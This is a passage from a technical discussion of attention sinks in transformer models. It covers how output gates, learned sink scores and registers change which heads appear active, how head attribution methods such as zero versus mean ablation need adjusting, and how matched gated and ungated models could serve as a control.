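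The 3.80 may have another explanation, because the classification uses attention weights and value lengths but not the gate. A head with a closed gate writes almost nothing even if the sink's value vector is long, so training puts little pressure on that vector to shrink. Some of the apparent broadcasts may be heads that the gate has switched off. The lower count with the global pathway doesn't settle this, since the penalty also acts on the attention output before gating. Multiplying each head's output by its gate before classifying the sink would distinguish the two explanations.

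Registers, which are extra tokens without image content, instead move the sink to a new token. In a version of DINOv2 with four registers, they take nearly all the sink attention that image patches and the classification token would otherwise receive. Most of the resulting sinks have short value vectors, and a smaller group has sizeable ones. Anyone using a score that tracks only the patches and the classification token would wrongly conclude that the sink is gone.

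A model given an alternative might not use it. In the paper's artificial broadcast task, the strongest sink in the second layer still received 91 percent of the attention after the global pathway was added without the penalty. Adding the penalty as well reduced its share to 6 percent.

### Counting the gate in a head's activity

One equation covers all these designs. It extends the earlier split into a sink part $a\,s$ and a content part $(1-a)\,c$ with the weight $\beta$ on the extra softmax term and a headwise gate $G$:

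$$r = G\,\big(a\,s + (1 - a - \beta)\,c\big)$$

An ordinary head has $G = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The effective weight on the text is $G(1-a-\beta)$, and three invented heads show why the sink weight alone is misleading:

| Design | $a$ | $\beta$ | $G$ | Effective weight on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Learned sink score | 0.02 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Output gate | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

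All three bring in equally little from the text, but only the first would count as a sink head.

Fu and colleagues score heads in a similar way. They average $1-a$ in ordinary models, $1-\beta$ in models with a learned sink score and $G$ in gated models. In Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next-80B, one model of each type, some heads score high and many score very low. Dormant heads are thus common in all three designs, and test prompts can miss what these heads do. Fu and colleagues call the score "importance", but it measures how open a head is, not how much its output matters. It also accounts for only one way of closing a head, so it would overrate a head that uses both a learned score and the first token as sinks.

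Head attribution methods need adjusting for these models. In a model with a learned sink score, rescaling the attention weights to sum to one makes an idle head look fully active. In a gated model, direct logit attribution has to use the head's output after the gate. At $G = 0.05$, using the ungated output would overstate the head's direct effect twentyfold.

Forcing the gate open has much the same effect as masking an ordinary sink, because it releases content that the head normally suppresses. Gradient estimates can also fail as they can with an ordinary sink, because the derivative of a sigmoid gate with respect to its input is $G(1-G)$, which is close to zero when the gate is nearly closed. Attribution patching can therefore miss an earlier component that would open the gate.

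A learned sink score has no value vector, so it cannot add a constant vector to a head's output. A head can still add one by attending to the first token, and a gated head can add a nearly constant vector taken from any token. Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation is therefore still useful even when first-token attention is low.

### Matched models as a control

Whether a model has sinks depends on its design and training, so one could train two otherwise similar models, one with sinks and one without, and run the same head attribution on both. If sinks cause zero ablation to exaggerate the role of heads, the results of zero and mean ablation should differ less in the model without sinks.

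Suitable pairs of models already exist. Qiu and colleagues trained their gated and ungated models on the same data, and in a set of 1.7-billion-parameter models they narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep parameter counts equal. They compared perplexity, test scores and attention patterns, but not which heads produce a given behaviour. The 2026 comparison of attention mechanisms and the vision experiments did not compare head attributions either. The control therefore appears to be untried, although another study may have used it.

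Three problems limit what such a comparison could show. Heads in separately trained models do not correspond one to one, so researchers could compare only totals, such as how many heads have a large effect under zero ablation but a small one under mean ablation. The amount of sink attention also varies widely between training runs, so comparing a single pair of models would prove little. A gate also adds a non-linear step and may change how heads share information, and either could alter the attributions independently of sinks.

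A model with a zero-valued slot, like the small ones that Gu and colleagues trained, would be a cleaner comparison than a gated model. Its heads could still turn off, but the sink would no longer add a constant to their output. If the gap between zero and mean ablation were as large in such a model, sink values could not be the cause.

Another option is to change only the training objective. In the 2026 comparison, the softmax model gave the first token 4.9 percent of its attention when the loss covered only the final answer, and 31.6 percent when it covered every position. The three runs with the answer-only loss ranged from 4.6 to 5.1 percent. Recall was similar under both objectives, at 33.3 and 32.0 percent, but returning an arbitrary value from the context would score 25 percent. Comparing the two models' heads would be of little use without a task that both models solve well.
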